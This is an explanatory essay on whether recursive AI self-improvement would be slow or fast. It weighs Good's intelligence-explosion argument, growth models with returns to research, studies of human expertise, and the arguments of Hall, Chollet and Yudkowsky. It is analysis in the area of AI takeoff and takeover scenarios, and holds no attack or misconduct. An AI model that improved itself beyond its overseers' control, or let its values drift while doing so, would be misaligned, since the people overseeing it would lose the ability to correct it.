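# Whether AI systems could improve themselves slowly, and what human learning shows about it

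## What recursive self-improvement is, and three meanings of "slow"

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. People may take part at every stage or at none. The idea dates from the early 1960s, and for most of its history it was speculation, because no machine could do a useful share of an AI researcher's work. AI agents now write code, run experiments and draft research papers, so the speed of recursive self-improvement has become a practical question. Some writers expect AI to go from human-level to far superhuman ability within months, while others expect a long run of gradual gains. Both groups compare training an AI system with how a person becomes an expert, but they draw opposite lessons.

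The disagreement is partly factual and partly about what the terms mean. "Recursive self-improvement" has several definitions in current use, and "slow" has at least three.

### From Good's argument to current usage

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in talks in 1962 and 1963, which he developed into the paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

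Good put no dates or rates on this. His one remark about the pace of self-improvement suggests a gradual process. In a science fiction story he had read, a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine "could gradually improve itself out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. He was more specific about the gap between ordinary intelligence and ultraintelligence. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that nobody had reason to build a machine with the intelligence of a man, since the usual method of making brains is easier. Good answered that if a machine of ordinary intelligence were possible, a machine of twice the cost could probably be ultraintelligent. He offered no evidence for this guess that the gap is small.

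The explosion does not follow from the premises as Good stated them. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine designs a successor that is 10% better, that successor designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that there may be no explosion if new ideas become harder to find or if the loop runs short of some other input.

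The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham and colleagues credit the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it from 2001 onwards, and plausibly with coining it, but complain that people now use it inconsistently. Its meanings range from any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost everything since the dawn of humanity, to only a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. *ReSI* (2026) reports a scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that distinguishes three kinds of system: one that merely modifies itself, one that improves within a fixed algorithm, and one in which each new version is better at optimising the versions after it. He calls only the third "recursive". *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Many AI agents already improve what research produces,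 such as the efficiency of a training run, without making the research process itself more efficient. On this view, self-improvement becomes recursive when the agents start working on the research process.

A broader sense of the term is more useful for asking about speed, because it leaves the speed open. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AI that facilitates its own research and development, with the improved systems then facilitating it further, and adds that the "self" is purely structural. No single machine has to rewrite its own code. A company whose present model helps its staff train the next one already has a loop of this kind, however weak. Definitions of "intelligence explosion", by contrast, often rule out a slow one. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defined the explosion as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole,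 and *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, also includes a rapid increase in its definition.

Even in the broad sense, three situations get run together. The mildest is AI that helps people do research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of about 1,250 papers, relays a scale from an essay by the AI company Anthropic. The scale starts with people writing all the code, as they did before 2023, and moves through chatbots that assist with coding and agents that code on their own to agents that delegate to other agents. At its far end are agents that design and train their own successors. By then AI does all of the research, which is the second situation, full automation. (A company might be able to automate everything and still employ researchers, Cunningham and colleagues note, because of regulation or slow adoption.)

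The third situation, self-sustaining acceleration, concerns the growth rate rather than who does the work. It means that progress speeds up through AI's own contribution, without growth in human labour, the computing power used for training, or other outside inputs. A laboratory could hand all its research to AI and still see progress slow down, if each new idea were sufficiently harder to find than the last. Progress could also accelerate with a constant human staff, if AI assistance became strong enough for each improvement to more than offset the greater difficulty of the next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore places the transition at a stability boundary in the whole research system, rather than at a particular level of intelligence. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that AI development has not yet reached self-sustaining acceleration.

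### Three things "slow" can mean

Someone who expects recursive self-improvement to be slow may mean that each cycle takes a long time. A cycle consists of finding ideas, testing them, training a new system and putting it to work on the next round. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, put the main training phase alone at several months of continuous work in large data centres for the most powerful systems. If each generation can produce only a somewhat better successor, and every successor needs months of training, the loop will run slowly.

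Developers can choose how long a training run takes, though. Forethought gives the example of a two-month training run and a 30-fold gain in training efficiency. A developer could use the entire gain to train a bigger model, or could cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain for size.

"Slow" can also mean that the gains fade, with each doubling in quality taking longer than the one before. This doesn't depend on how long each improvement cycle lasts. Even if every cycle took a week, the gains would be fading if one doubling took ten cycles and the next took thirty.

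The remaining sense concerns the human range, the span of performance on a task from a novice or ordinary person to the best person alive. AI passes through that range gradually if many successive improvements fall inside it, producing first a system at the level of a student, then one at the level of a competent professional, and then one that matches the leading expert. It jumps the range if a single improvement takes it from below the student to above the expert. Good's guess about doubling the cost implies something close to a jump, while Forethought considers the human range of cognitive ability to be wide. "Gradual" in this sense refers to the number of steps, and a system can take many steps in a short time.

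### The simplest growth model

A small amount of algebra shows how these meanings come apart. Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful thinking it gets out of a given stock of chips, and let *R* stand for all the research effort that has gone into it so far. The model needs two assumptions. One ties quality to effort:

*A* = *R*^*r*

The exponent *r* is the returns to research. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* explains it as the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles once. With *r* = 2, doubling total effort quadruples quality. With *r* = 0.5, total effort must quadruple for quality to double.

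The other assumption is that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of hardware. When software becomes twice as good, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number each getting twice as much done, so the effort supplied per month also doubles. Monthly effort is therefore proportional to *A*.

Now compare one doubling of quality with the next. To double *A*, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). The next doubling starts from a total that is already larger by that factor and has to multiply it by the same factor again, so it takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much fresh effort as the doubling before. Effort meanwhile arrives twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the result:

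time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Each doubling takes longer than the last if *r* is below 1, because this ratio is then greater than one, and less time if *r* is above 1. The figures below are illustrative, not measured, and assume that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Returns to research | Extra effort for each new doubling | First four doublings, in months | Time to a 16-fold gain |
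|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 | 4 times the last | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 180 months |
| *r* = 1 | 2 times the last | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 48 months |
| *r* = 2 | 1.4 times the last | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | about 31 months |

With *r* = 0.5, quality grows by the same absolute amount every year, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling. With *r* = 1, quality grows exponentially at a steady rate. With *r* = 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Taken literally, the model has software reaching infinite quality after 12 ÷ (1 − 0.707), or about 41, months.

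No real system does that. Forethought expects *r* to fall as software approaches the best that a given stock of hardware can support, and to reach zero at that limit, where further research would not help. A loop might therefore accelerate for a while and fade later. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for this, and add that even a temporary spurt would be notable. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that a 1% rise in the level of software increases the rate of improvement by more than 1%, which means an elasticity above one. In the simple model that elasticity is 2 − 1/*r*, so it exceeds one exactly when *r* does.

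Forethought illustrates this without exponents. A single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same hardware can run two researchers. If the second doubling needs six papers and the third needs eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling needs only three papers, and the requirement keeps rising by half each time, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1, and even an infinite series of them would take no more than 8 months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress slows only if the number of papers needed more than doubles each time the workforce doubles.

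Forethought's theoretical reason for expecting quality to follow a power of effort is that researchers find the easier ideas first, so steady progress needs ever more work, while each idea improves software by some proportion of its current level. There is also indirect evidence from industries ranging from shipbuilding to solar panels, where costs have fallen by a fairly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, in some cases for decades. But that is evidence about production more than about research, and Forethought concedes that the pattern could be an artefact. The value of *r* is even less certain. Forethought's best guess for fixed hardware runs from about 0.5 to 2, on both sides of the critical threshold, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the work so far has used flawed data and models.

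The model also omits experiment compute, the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas, and the waste when very many researchers work in parallel. It has no minimum cycle length either, though the outcome can depend on whether training runs can keep getting shorter. If no doubling in the *r* = 2 sequence can take less than six months, because each one requires a new training run, the doublings take 12, 8.5, 6, 6, 6 months and so on, and growth becomes exponential instead of explosive.

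### Fading can be fast, and accelerating can take years

In the table above, every first doubling took 12 months, but that time actually depends on how many AI researchers the hardware can run at the start and how good they are. Suppose the first doubling takes one month and *r* is still 0.5, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The next two then take two months and four, so the loop produces an eightfold gain in seven months even though it slows down the whole time.

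Forethought works through a milder case, with *r* = 0.7 and the same one-month start. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year before the slowdown becomes substantial. The report very roughly compares this with the yearly gain of leading AI systems at the time from software, hardware and spending combined. So even strong evidence of diminishing returns does not show that progress would be slow in the first year.

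The width of the human range is a further unknown, and neither the starting speed nor *r* determines it. Suppose that getting from the bottom of the range to the top takes two doublings of software quality in one world and ten in another. The time AI spends inside the range is then as follows (again, the numbers only illustrate the model):

| First doubling | Returns to research | Narrow range, 2 doublings | Wide range, 10 doublings |
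|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | *r* = 0.5 | 36 months | 1,023 years |
| 12 months | *r* = 2 | 20 months | 40 months |
| 1 month | *r* = 0.5 | 3 months | 85 years |
| 1 month | *r* = 2 | under 2 months | just over 3 months |

In the two middle rows, the loop that starts fast and fades crosses a narrow range in 3 months, while the loop that starts slowly and accelerates takes 20 months. Across a wide range, the first loop takes 85 years and the second takes 40 months. Knowing only that cycles are long, or only that gains are fading, is therefore not enough to tell how long the improvement will take. Fuller forecasting models separate these quantities for the same reason. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, for example, has separate parameters for the initial speed-up, *r*, and the distance between the first fully automated research systems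 and the limits of software.

### The comparison with human learning

All three quantities are hard to observe in advance, which is largely why an analogy with people is appealing. The analogy is older than Good's paper. Alan Turing's report *Intelligent Machinery* started from the premise that human intelligence reaches its potential only with suitable education, and explored a similar teaching process for machines, using rewards and punishments. Good expected the instruction of an ultraintelligent machine to "resemble that of a child", and wanted the machine to be fluent in ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it rapidly.

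The analogy with human learning can be used to argue that self-improvement will be slow or that it will be fast. People need many years of teaching, practice and correction to become experts, so one argument is that AI systems will also need a long apprenticeship, and a longer one once they have no better teacher. The opposing argument is that a child with an ordinary brain can become an expert within a couple of decades on far less data than an AI system consumes, so a machine that learned as efficiently, but at machine speed, would reach and pass that level in a small fraction of the time.

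## The case for slow improvement from how people become experts

People need years of care and schooling before they specialise in anything, and then about another decade to become experts. Throughout, they rely on teachers, books and the methods that earlier generations worked out.

The argument that AI, like people, will improve slowly has six premises. The first four are about people, and the last two apply those claims to AI.

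1. (People) Nobody reaches the highest level of a demanding field quickly, however gifted. Preparation takes about ten years.
2. (People) Much of an expert's ability comes from outside the expert: from teachers, training methods and a stock of shared knowledge.
3. (People) Those who reach the top do not go on to improve faster and faster. Only whole communities keep improving for generations, and they do it gradually.
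4. (People) As the stock of knowledge grows, newcomers have more to learn before they can add to it.
5. (Carries over to AI) AI systems that do research will gain and extend their abilities in the same way, through long training with feedback and by drawing on shared knowledge.
6. (Carries over to AI) The process is slow because of the nature of learning and discovery, and not because of anything peculiar to human bodies and lives.

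If all six premises hold, AI will improve gradually even after it matches human researchers. Psychologists have studied the first in detail. The sixth is the weakest, and evidence about people isn't enough to settle it.

### At least ten years

The best-known research on how long expertise takes comes from the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson. His 1993 paper with Krampe and Tesch-Romer, *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, gathered evidence from many fields that people need ten or more years of preparation to perform at an international level. Simon and Chase had observed in 1973 that no chess player became a grandmaster with less than about a decade of intense work. Even Bobby Fischer took about nine years. Composers took about 20 years on average from first studying music to writing an outstanding piece.

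Experience alone did not produce experts. In one study that Ericsson and colleagues cite, typesetters with around ten years in the job improved by between 58% and 97% over 20 weeks once they could earn a bonus for better work, so they had spent years performing far below their potential. Ericsson and colleagues argue that people improve through *deliberate practice*, activity specially designed to raise performance. The learner works on a task of suitable difficulty, gets immediate feedback and repeats it. Ordinary work offers little of this. A baseball batter may face only 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, but several hundred in a practice session of the same length.

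The central study compared three groups of ten violin students in West Berlin. The best group were students whose professors thought they could become international soloists, the good group were other good students from the same department, and the future teachers were students in a music education department with lower admission standards. Each student kept a diary for a week and estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since taking up the violin. By age 18, the best group had practised for an average of 7,410 hours, the good group for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420. Ericsson and colleagues concluded that practice accounts for most of what people usually put down to talent.

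The diaries also help explain why expertise takes so long. The two stronger groups practised alone for about three and a half hours a day, in sessions averaging 80 minutes, and they slept more than the future teachers, partly by napping in the afternoon. Deliberate practice is tiring, which limits how much people can do each day. At three and a half hours a day, 10,000 hours of practice takes nearly eight years. A learner that never tired could practise around the clock and finish in about 14 months.

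### Practice explains less than it seemed to

If hours of practice determined ability, people with similar totals should perform at similar levels. Mostly they don't. Macnamara et al. (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, pooled 88 studies with 11,135 participants to find how much of the variation in performance between people goes with variation in their accumulated practice. They later corrected their figures, and Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, give the corrected total as 14%. It varied widely by field:

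| Field | Share of variation explained (corrected) | Results pooled (2014 count) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 24% | 11 |
| Music | 23% | 28 |
| Sports | 20% | 60 |
| Education | 5% | 51 |
| Professions | 1% | 7 |

The figure for professions comes from only 321 people, so it is weak evidence about scientists or engineers. In the original analysis, practice explained 20% of the variation when people recalled their hours in an interview, but only 5% when they or a computer logged the hours as they went. Practice explained the most variation in predictable activities such as running (24%) and the least in unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency (4%). AI research is presumably closer to the unpredictable activities, since nobody knows beforehand which ideas will work.

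Ericsson rejected 87 of the 88 studies, saying they did not measure deliberate practice as he defined it. Hambrick and colleagues reply that he had cited several of those studies as evidence for his view, and that he kept changing whether his definition required a teacher to design the practice.

The violin study's result was also weaker when the study was repeated. Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, tested 39 students in Cleveland, 13 in each group. This time the interviewers did not know which group a student belonged to, and the students did not know the purpose of the study. By the age of 18 the best violinists had practised for 8,224 hours on average and the good ones for 9,844, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the least accomplished group had practised clearly less, at 4,558 hours. The overall effect accounted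 for 26% of the variation, about half the original 48%. Both samples were small, and Macnamara is an author of all three of these critical works, but the replication used the stricter procedure.

Everyone might still need thousands of hours of practice, even if something else explains the gap between a good violinist and a great one. Hambrick and colleagues distinguish whether training improves a given person from whether differences in training explain differences between people. All 39 students in Cleveland had played for at least ten years, so the first premise still holds as a claim about the minimum practice needed.

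The sixth premise is weaker. Hambrick and colleagues describe a study of 90 members of a chess club in Buenos Aires, in which players who reached master level estimated that it had taken them between 3,016 and 23,608 hours. Some of that spread must come from bad memory. But if the difficulty of chess itself determined how long it takes to learn, the players' times should not differ by a factor of nearly eight. These players all had human brains, so a quite different kind of learner could fall well outside that range.

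More recent work adds a point in favour of slow improvement. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) observe in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* that earlier research mostly looked at young performers and at people below the very top. Exceptional young performers had risen fast within one narrow discipline, whereas world-class adults had tended to progress gradually while practising several disciplines. If something similar held for machines, fast early progress on a narrow set of tasks would be a poor guide to how soon a system surpasses the best people. This is only a suggestion, because the finding concerns human careers.

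### What teachers and institutions preserve

The history of training supports the second premise well. Ericsson and colleagues report that the winning speed at the world typing championship rose from 82 words a minute in 1904 to 147 in 1923. Two leading violinists of Tchaikovsky's time turned down his violin concerto as unplayable, but it is now part of the standard repertory. Human biology cannot have changed much in that time. Better equipment explains some of the gains in fields like these, but Ericsson and colleagues attribute most of them to longer, harder and better-organised training.

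Methods also matter within a single lifetime. In experiments on memory for digits, a person who only rehearsed the numbers hardly improved, while one who discovered an efficient way to store and retrieve them improved more than tenfold. A teacher can teach such a method in an afternoon. Schooling also seems to do more than pass on facts. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob concluded that additional years of education raise scores on intelligence tests.

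Research on *cumulative culture*, by Michael Tomasello and Joseph Henrich among others, offers a mechanism for slow improvement. People copy one another accurately enough that improvements outlive their inventors, and the next generation can build on them instead of rediscovering them. Knowledge can therefore grow without any individual being very inventive. The computer scientist John Storrs Hall makes the same point in *Self-improving AI* (2007), a paper on whether machines could improve themselves without limit. He argues that people rely on remembered and copied skills almost all the time, and that their creativity, combined with imitation, is just enough to build up human knowledge over centuries.

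Learning what others already know is much easier than adding to it, which favours gradual improvement. Ericsson and colleagues divide an expert's preparation into three phases, from first acquaintance with a field to full-time commitment, and add a fourth for the few who go beyond what their teachers know. That last phase is long. On average, 120 leading scientists of the nineteenth century first published at 25 and produced their greatest work at 35. An AI system trained on human knowledge could likewise learn quickly what people already know and then slow down, because nobody could teach it what comes next.

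Reaching the frontier of a field may also be getting harder. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. Each generation of inventors has more to learn than the last before contributing anything new, so inventors make their first invention later, specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams. Better teaching makes the frontier easier to reach, as the history of the Tchaikovsky concerto illustrates. But if inventors now start later than they used to, teaching has not kept up with the growth of knowledge.

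How far this applies to AI depends on how AI systems learn. Developers have built their own system for teaching them, with human examples, graders and simulated tasks, so the fifth premise is not far-fetched. But the burden of knowledge has two parts. The first is that every newcomer has to be educated from the beginning. AI largely avoids this, because a developer can copy a trained model instead of training another from scratch. The second is that the remaining discoveries may be harder in themselves, which copying a model would not change.

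### Science improves itself without exploding

The third premise moves from individuals to institutions. The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, defended it in a 2017 essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that a person's abilities lie largely in culture and tools, outside the brain, and that science has long been a self-improving system without exploding. (Yudkowsky disputed the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the research institute he co-founded.)

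In an interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, Chollet called self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" and said that one can accelerate any problem-solving process. But he objects that "no system exists in isolation", so improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. If a research project spent half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments, for example, infinitely fast thinkers would only double its speed, and all further progress would then depend on the experiments. He similarly argues that something other than their brains limits what very smart people achieve. Chollet has since set up a laboratory, NDEA, which aims to build an AI that improves itself through experience and speeds up science, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*. This aim is consistent with his expectation that self-improvement will not lead to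 an explosion.

The economist Robin Hanson extends the argument to firms. People and firms can both use what they gain to become better at improving themselves, yet neither has pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. Firms are the better comparison because they lack some of the limits of a single person. A company can outlive its founders, replace any of its parts, copy a successful method across its branches and spend its profits on research. If the ability to improve oneself were enough for runaway growth, some company should have achieved it by now. But a company can't copy its best engineer and has to recruit from the same slowly growing population as its rivals, a limit that a firm staffed by software wouldn't have.

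Hall argues that even if people can, given enough time, build an AI equal to themselves, and that AI can build another at the same level, it doesn't follow that either could build something better, let alone keep doing so without end. Hall calls the capacity for unlimited self-improvement "universality" and asks whether anything has it. Chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build a chimpanzee-level AI. Individual people don't show runaway improvement either. They learn fast in childhood and then settle into a stable understanding of the world. Early AI programs that tried to extend themselves, such as Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko in the 1970s and 1980s, worked well at first and then stalled.

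Every learner needs a bias, meaning a built-in expectation about which patterns to look for. A stronger bias makes learning faster but narrower. A learner that improves quickly is therefore likely to get stuck, because its expectations keep it from finding anything better.

Hall nonetheless thinks unlimited improvement is possible, because he sees no upper bound to what a scientific community can learn. A single scientist may be stuck with the wrong bias for life, but a community contains many biases, and somebody's will eventually fit the problem, as Alfred Wegener's did when he proposed continental drift against the orthodoxy of geology. Hall concludes that an AI at the level of an average person would not be enough for unlimited feedback. It would take a community of AIs as good as research scientists, so any takeoff would come more slowly than people had imagined.

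Some of Hall's practical reasons for expecting delay have held up better than others. He predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but writing code was one of the first professional skills that AI agents acquired. He also noted that people take years to grow up and another decade to become experts. However, he calculated that ten years of hardware progress would let human-level software run a thousand times faster at the same cost, and at that speed a decade of study takes less than four days. His idea of a community still holds up. Running a million copies of one model is easy compared with educating a million scientists, but the copies share the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so they might amount to one very fast scientist rather than a community in Hall's sense.

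### Which limit makes people slow?

Teaching and institutions have made people more capable, but always gradually. People work under many limits at once, and the historical record doesn't separate the effects of those limits. We can learn something about machines from this slowness if it comes from the difficulty of finding things out, but not if it comes from tiredness and mortality.

| Limit on people | Example | Would it bind AI? |
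|---|---|---|
| Daily effort | About 3.5 hours of solitary practice a day | No, training can run around the clock |
| Relearning in each generation | A decade of preparation for every new expert | Mostly not, since developers can copy a trained model |
| A brain that nobody can redesign | No runaway improvement in individuals | No, a successor can have a new design or more hardware |
| Scarce feedback | 5 to 15 pitches in a baseball game | In part: simulations help where they resemble the real task |
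| Time to test ideas and build things | Years between a theory and its use | Yes, though by how much depends on the field |
| Discoveries that get harder | More effort for each new advance | Yes |

The limits at the top of the table explain much of why expertise takes ten years, but they don't apply to AI. The limits at the bottom matter more for improvement beyond the human level. The studies of violinists and chess players provide little evidence about them, because those people were mostly learning what others already knew.

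The simple growth model shows why a slowing learner is such weak evidence. Ericsson and colleagues note that in laboratory studies performance improves with practice according to a power law, the same mathematical form as *A* = *R*^*r*. The difference lies in the supply of effort. A student who becomes twice as good does not get twice as many hours in the day. If effort arrives at a constant rate, each doubling of ability takes 2^(1/*r*) times as long as the one before, and that number is greater than one for every positive value of *r*. Even with *r* = 2, each doubling takes the student 41% longer than the last. An AI workforce with the same *r* would speed up, because its effort doubles whenever its quality does. Human learners would therefore slow down whether or not AI were going to accelerate. (The *r* of one person's learning need not equal the *r* of AI research in any case.)

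Science as a whole is more informative, because the effort put into it has grown along with its results. Hall holds that science and technology have improved exponentially through positive feedback. But Chollet said on the AI Podcast that progress is not exploding, and that the growing number of published papers measures the resources science consumes rather than what it achieves. He prefers to measure progress by the number of significant advances in a given period.

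The two views are closer than they look. If the number of significant advances per decade stays level and each one improves technology by a fixed percentage, technology grows exponentially, as Hall says. Neither description gives the value of *r*, because exponential inputs produce exponential outputs whatever *r* is. *r* is the growth rate of technology's quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. If research effort grew by 4% a year and the quality of technology by 2%, *r* would be 0.5, and a loop that supplied its own research effort would slow down. If the two rates were swapped, *r* would be 2 and the loop would accelerate. If Chollet is right that science now needs far more people and money to produce advances at the same rate, that suggests a low *r*, and it is better evidence for slow self-improvement than anything in the study of violinists. It still would not show how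 fast the first few doublings would happen.

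## The case that human development points to fast improvement

Human learning can also support the case for fast self-improvement. A newborn baby can't walk or speak, but twenty years later that person may be doing original research. People who expect fast self-improvement focus on this development from infancy rather than on the decade of practice it takes to become an expert, and they expect a machine to go through it far more quickly.

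### The argument from childhood

*AI self-improvement is possible*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, sets the argument out in small labelled steps. In outline it runs as follows:

1. Humans have unusually long childhoods. Growing up slowly is a large disadvantage for a species, so it must bring some benefit. Horses grow bigger than people and do it faster, so the time must be going into the brain rather than the body.
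2. Deeper neural networks don't explain the delay. Signals need longer to cross more layers, so people would react more slowly than other animals of their size, and they don't. Yet children take longer than other young animals to learn to walk and run.
3. Better inborn settings, such as a better network design, don't explain it either. A learner with better settings usually does well from the start. Very clever adults were mostly clever children, and artificial networks that end up performing well tend to be ahead early in training. Human infants start out behind other animals.
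4. The remaining explanation is that children improve themselves. Their first, simple brain systems build more capable ones, whereas most animals only learn by trial, error and reward.
5. A system below adult human ability can therefore raise itself to that level.
6. Signals in wires travel about a million times as fast as signals in neurons, and transistors switch more than ten million times as fast as synapses respond. An AI system that processed everything in parallel could make the climb in five minutes to a day.

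The author's second observation in support of the claim about self-improvement is that someone on a diet may eat cake after deciding not to. The author infers that a simpler system, hunger, monitors her conscious plans and can override them. Such monitoring systems seem less capable than the thinking they monitor, but too adaptable to be hard-wired. The author therefore suggests that the brain develops in levels, each of which generates a more capable one. The diet example is weak evidence for a theory of brain development, since other designs could also produce the same behavior.

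The main argument works by elimination, so it fails if the list of explanations is incomplete. One commenter proposed another explanation, brain size at birth. A baby born with more than half its adult brain size would need another three months in the womb, and delivering a head that large would probably kill the mother. Babies are therefore born undeveloped for anatomical reasons that don't apply to AI. This explains helpless newborns better than long childhoods, because a child's brain is close to its adult size years before adulthood.

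Teaching is a better candidate explanation for those remaining years. A species that lives by copying what earlier generations worked out needs a long time to copy it. That would justify the burden of a long childhood at least as well as self-improvement does, and it supports the case for slow improvement, because the child's progress would then depend on teachers who are already at human level.

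The author also dismisses inborn settings too quickly. Hall's point about bias was that a learner with strong built-in expectations learns quickly but narrowly. A foal may walk within hours because it is born with most of what walking requires. A human infant with weaker expectations would start more slowly and get further, without improving itself in the author's sense. Comparing clever children with average ones can't rule this out, because all children presumably share much the same built-in expectations.

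Another commenter pointed out that child prodigies and outstanding adults are often different people. The author replied that the argument needs only the weaker claim that cleverer humans do not develop more slowly than others. The commenter agreed that self-improvement is possible, but added that "the shape of the curve is very important". Childhood provides little evidence about that shape beyond the human level, because people stop improving when they reach it.

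The author suggests two reasons why they stop. A mind that keeps rebuilding itself also changes its values, and the harm from that may eventually outweigh the gain in ability. High intelligence may also require a genetic precision that mutations rarely leave intact. A machine would not face the genetic limit, but its values could still drift. The author also argues against a general plateau, noting that early mammals changed more in becoming apes than apes did in becoming human, yet the later change brought the larger gain in intelligence. This is evidence that returns were not shrinking just below the human level, though the gains took millions of years to evolve.

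### From fast signals to fast learning

The post gives no calculation for its estimate of five minutes to a day, but the lower figure is about what the signal speeds imply. Eighteen years divided by a million is nine and a half minutes. Finishing within a day requires a speed-up of only about 6,600 times, so the upper figure allows for a lot of inefficiency.

Both figures are for hardware in which every connection has its own circuit, as in a brain. Today's AI chips reuse the same circuits for different parts of a network, and the author accepts that the time grows accordingly. If a chip had to process the network in 1,000 portions, one after another, five minutes would become three and a half days, and one day nearly three years.

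Faster signals don't speed up learning by the same factor, because some of the time spent learning is spent waiting for the outside world. A toddler learning to stand has to wait for her body to fall as well as for her neurons to fire. If such waits made up only 1% of an 18-year childhood, even an infinitely fast brain would need 66 days to grow up. At 10%, it would need almost two years. Accurate simulations can shorten some of these waits, but somebody has to build them first and check them against reality.

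Yudkowsky, a much better-known advocate of fast self-improvement, does not make this direct conversion. In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, he imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster and who have computers but can't do new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that their progress might speed up only 50-fold, partly because they would have to choose smaller experiments to avoid long waits. On the simplest assumption, that would mean about 2% of the original research time can't be shortened. A 50-fold gain is 5% of the raw speed advantage, but it would still compress fifty years of research into one.

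### How much experience does a learner need?

Chollet argued that intelligence develops only through experience in a particular environment. Yudkowsky agrees that a general learner needs some experience before it can solve a specific problem, but he objects that it may not need much, and that nobody has shown that gaining this experience takes three decades rather than three days.

He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the estimated probability of heads on the next flip is

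(*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2)

Before any flips, the rule gives a 50% chance of heads. Suppose the coin actually lands heads 73% of the time. If the first 12 flips include 9 heads, the estimate is already 71%, and with 146 heads in 200 flips it is 72.8%. A specialised predictor with 73% built in does better at the start, but its lead soon almost disappears, and it stays wrong on a coin with a different bias. A general predictor can therefore need very little extra experience. It is unclear how far this applies to research, because every coin flip gives an immediate and unambiguous result.

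Yudkowsky's main example is the board game Go. Future masters grow up playing strong opponents and studying a huge number of old games, and no human could reinvent all that alone and go on to beat the champions. The program AlphaGo also started from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none, and after three days of playing against itself it was far better than any person. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a more general system couldn't surpass human knowledge of reasoning or scientific method in the same way. He adds that humanity as a whole had no outside teacher either.

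The Go example shows that the time humans take to learn a skill is not a lower limit, and that a machine can master at least one demanding field without human teaching. But the rules of Go determine who has won, and a computer can play the real game as many times as needed. In science, a simulated experiment can only reveal what follows from the simulation. Humanity taught itself science, but this took thousands of years, in part because people had to test their ideas on the world.

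Chollet also cited feral children, who grow up outside human culture and may never acquire language. Yudkowsky compares them with animals that lack light in childhood. The part of the brain that handles vision develops badly in the dark, but that doesn't mean the ability to see is stored in the light. Light was reliably present as brains evolved, so they came to require it. Other people were reliably present too, so brains could come to require them in the same way. This weakens the inference that any learner needs what children need, but it leaves open how much of an adult's ability comes from teaching.

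Yudkowsky also denies that we can infer much about the limits of machines from the most capable humans. He argues that people are minor variations on one design. Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, and Einstein couldn't have had a complex mental ability that everyone else lacked. If such an ability needed ten inherited parts and each part occurred in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to refine the combination. Anyone who argues that no mind can be much more capable than the best human has to explain why the same reasoning, applied to the best chimpanzee, wouldn't have ruled out humans.

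Yudkowsky uses a chess game to dispute the idea that progress requires a community. Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves on an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky infers that people combine their abilities poorly because they have to exchange thoughts through slow speech. However, chess favours his argument, since one player who finds the best move needs nobody else. The game is therefore weak evidence against Hall's case for a community, which rested on variety.

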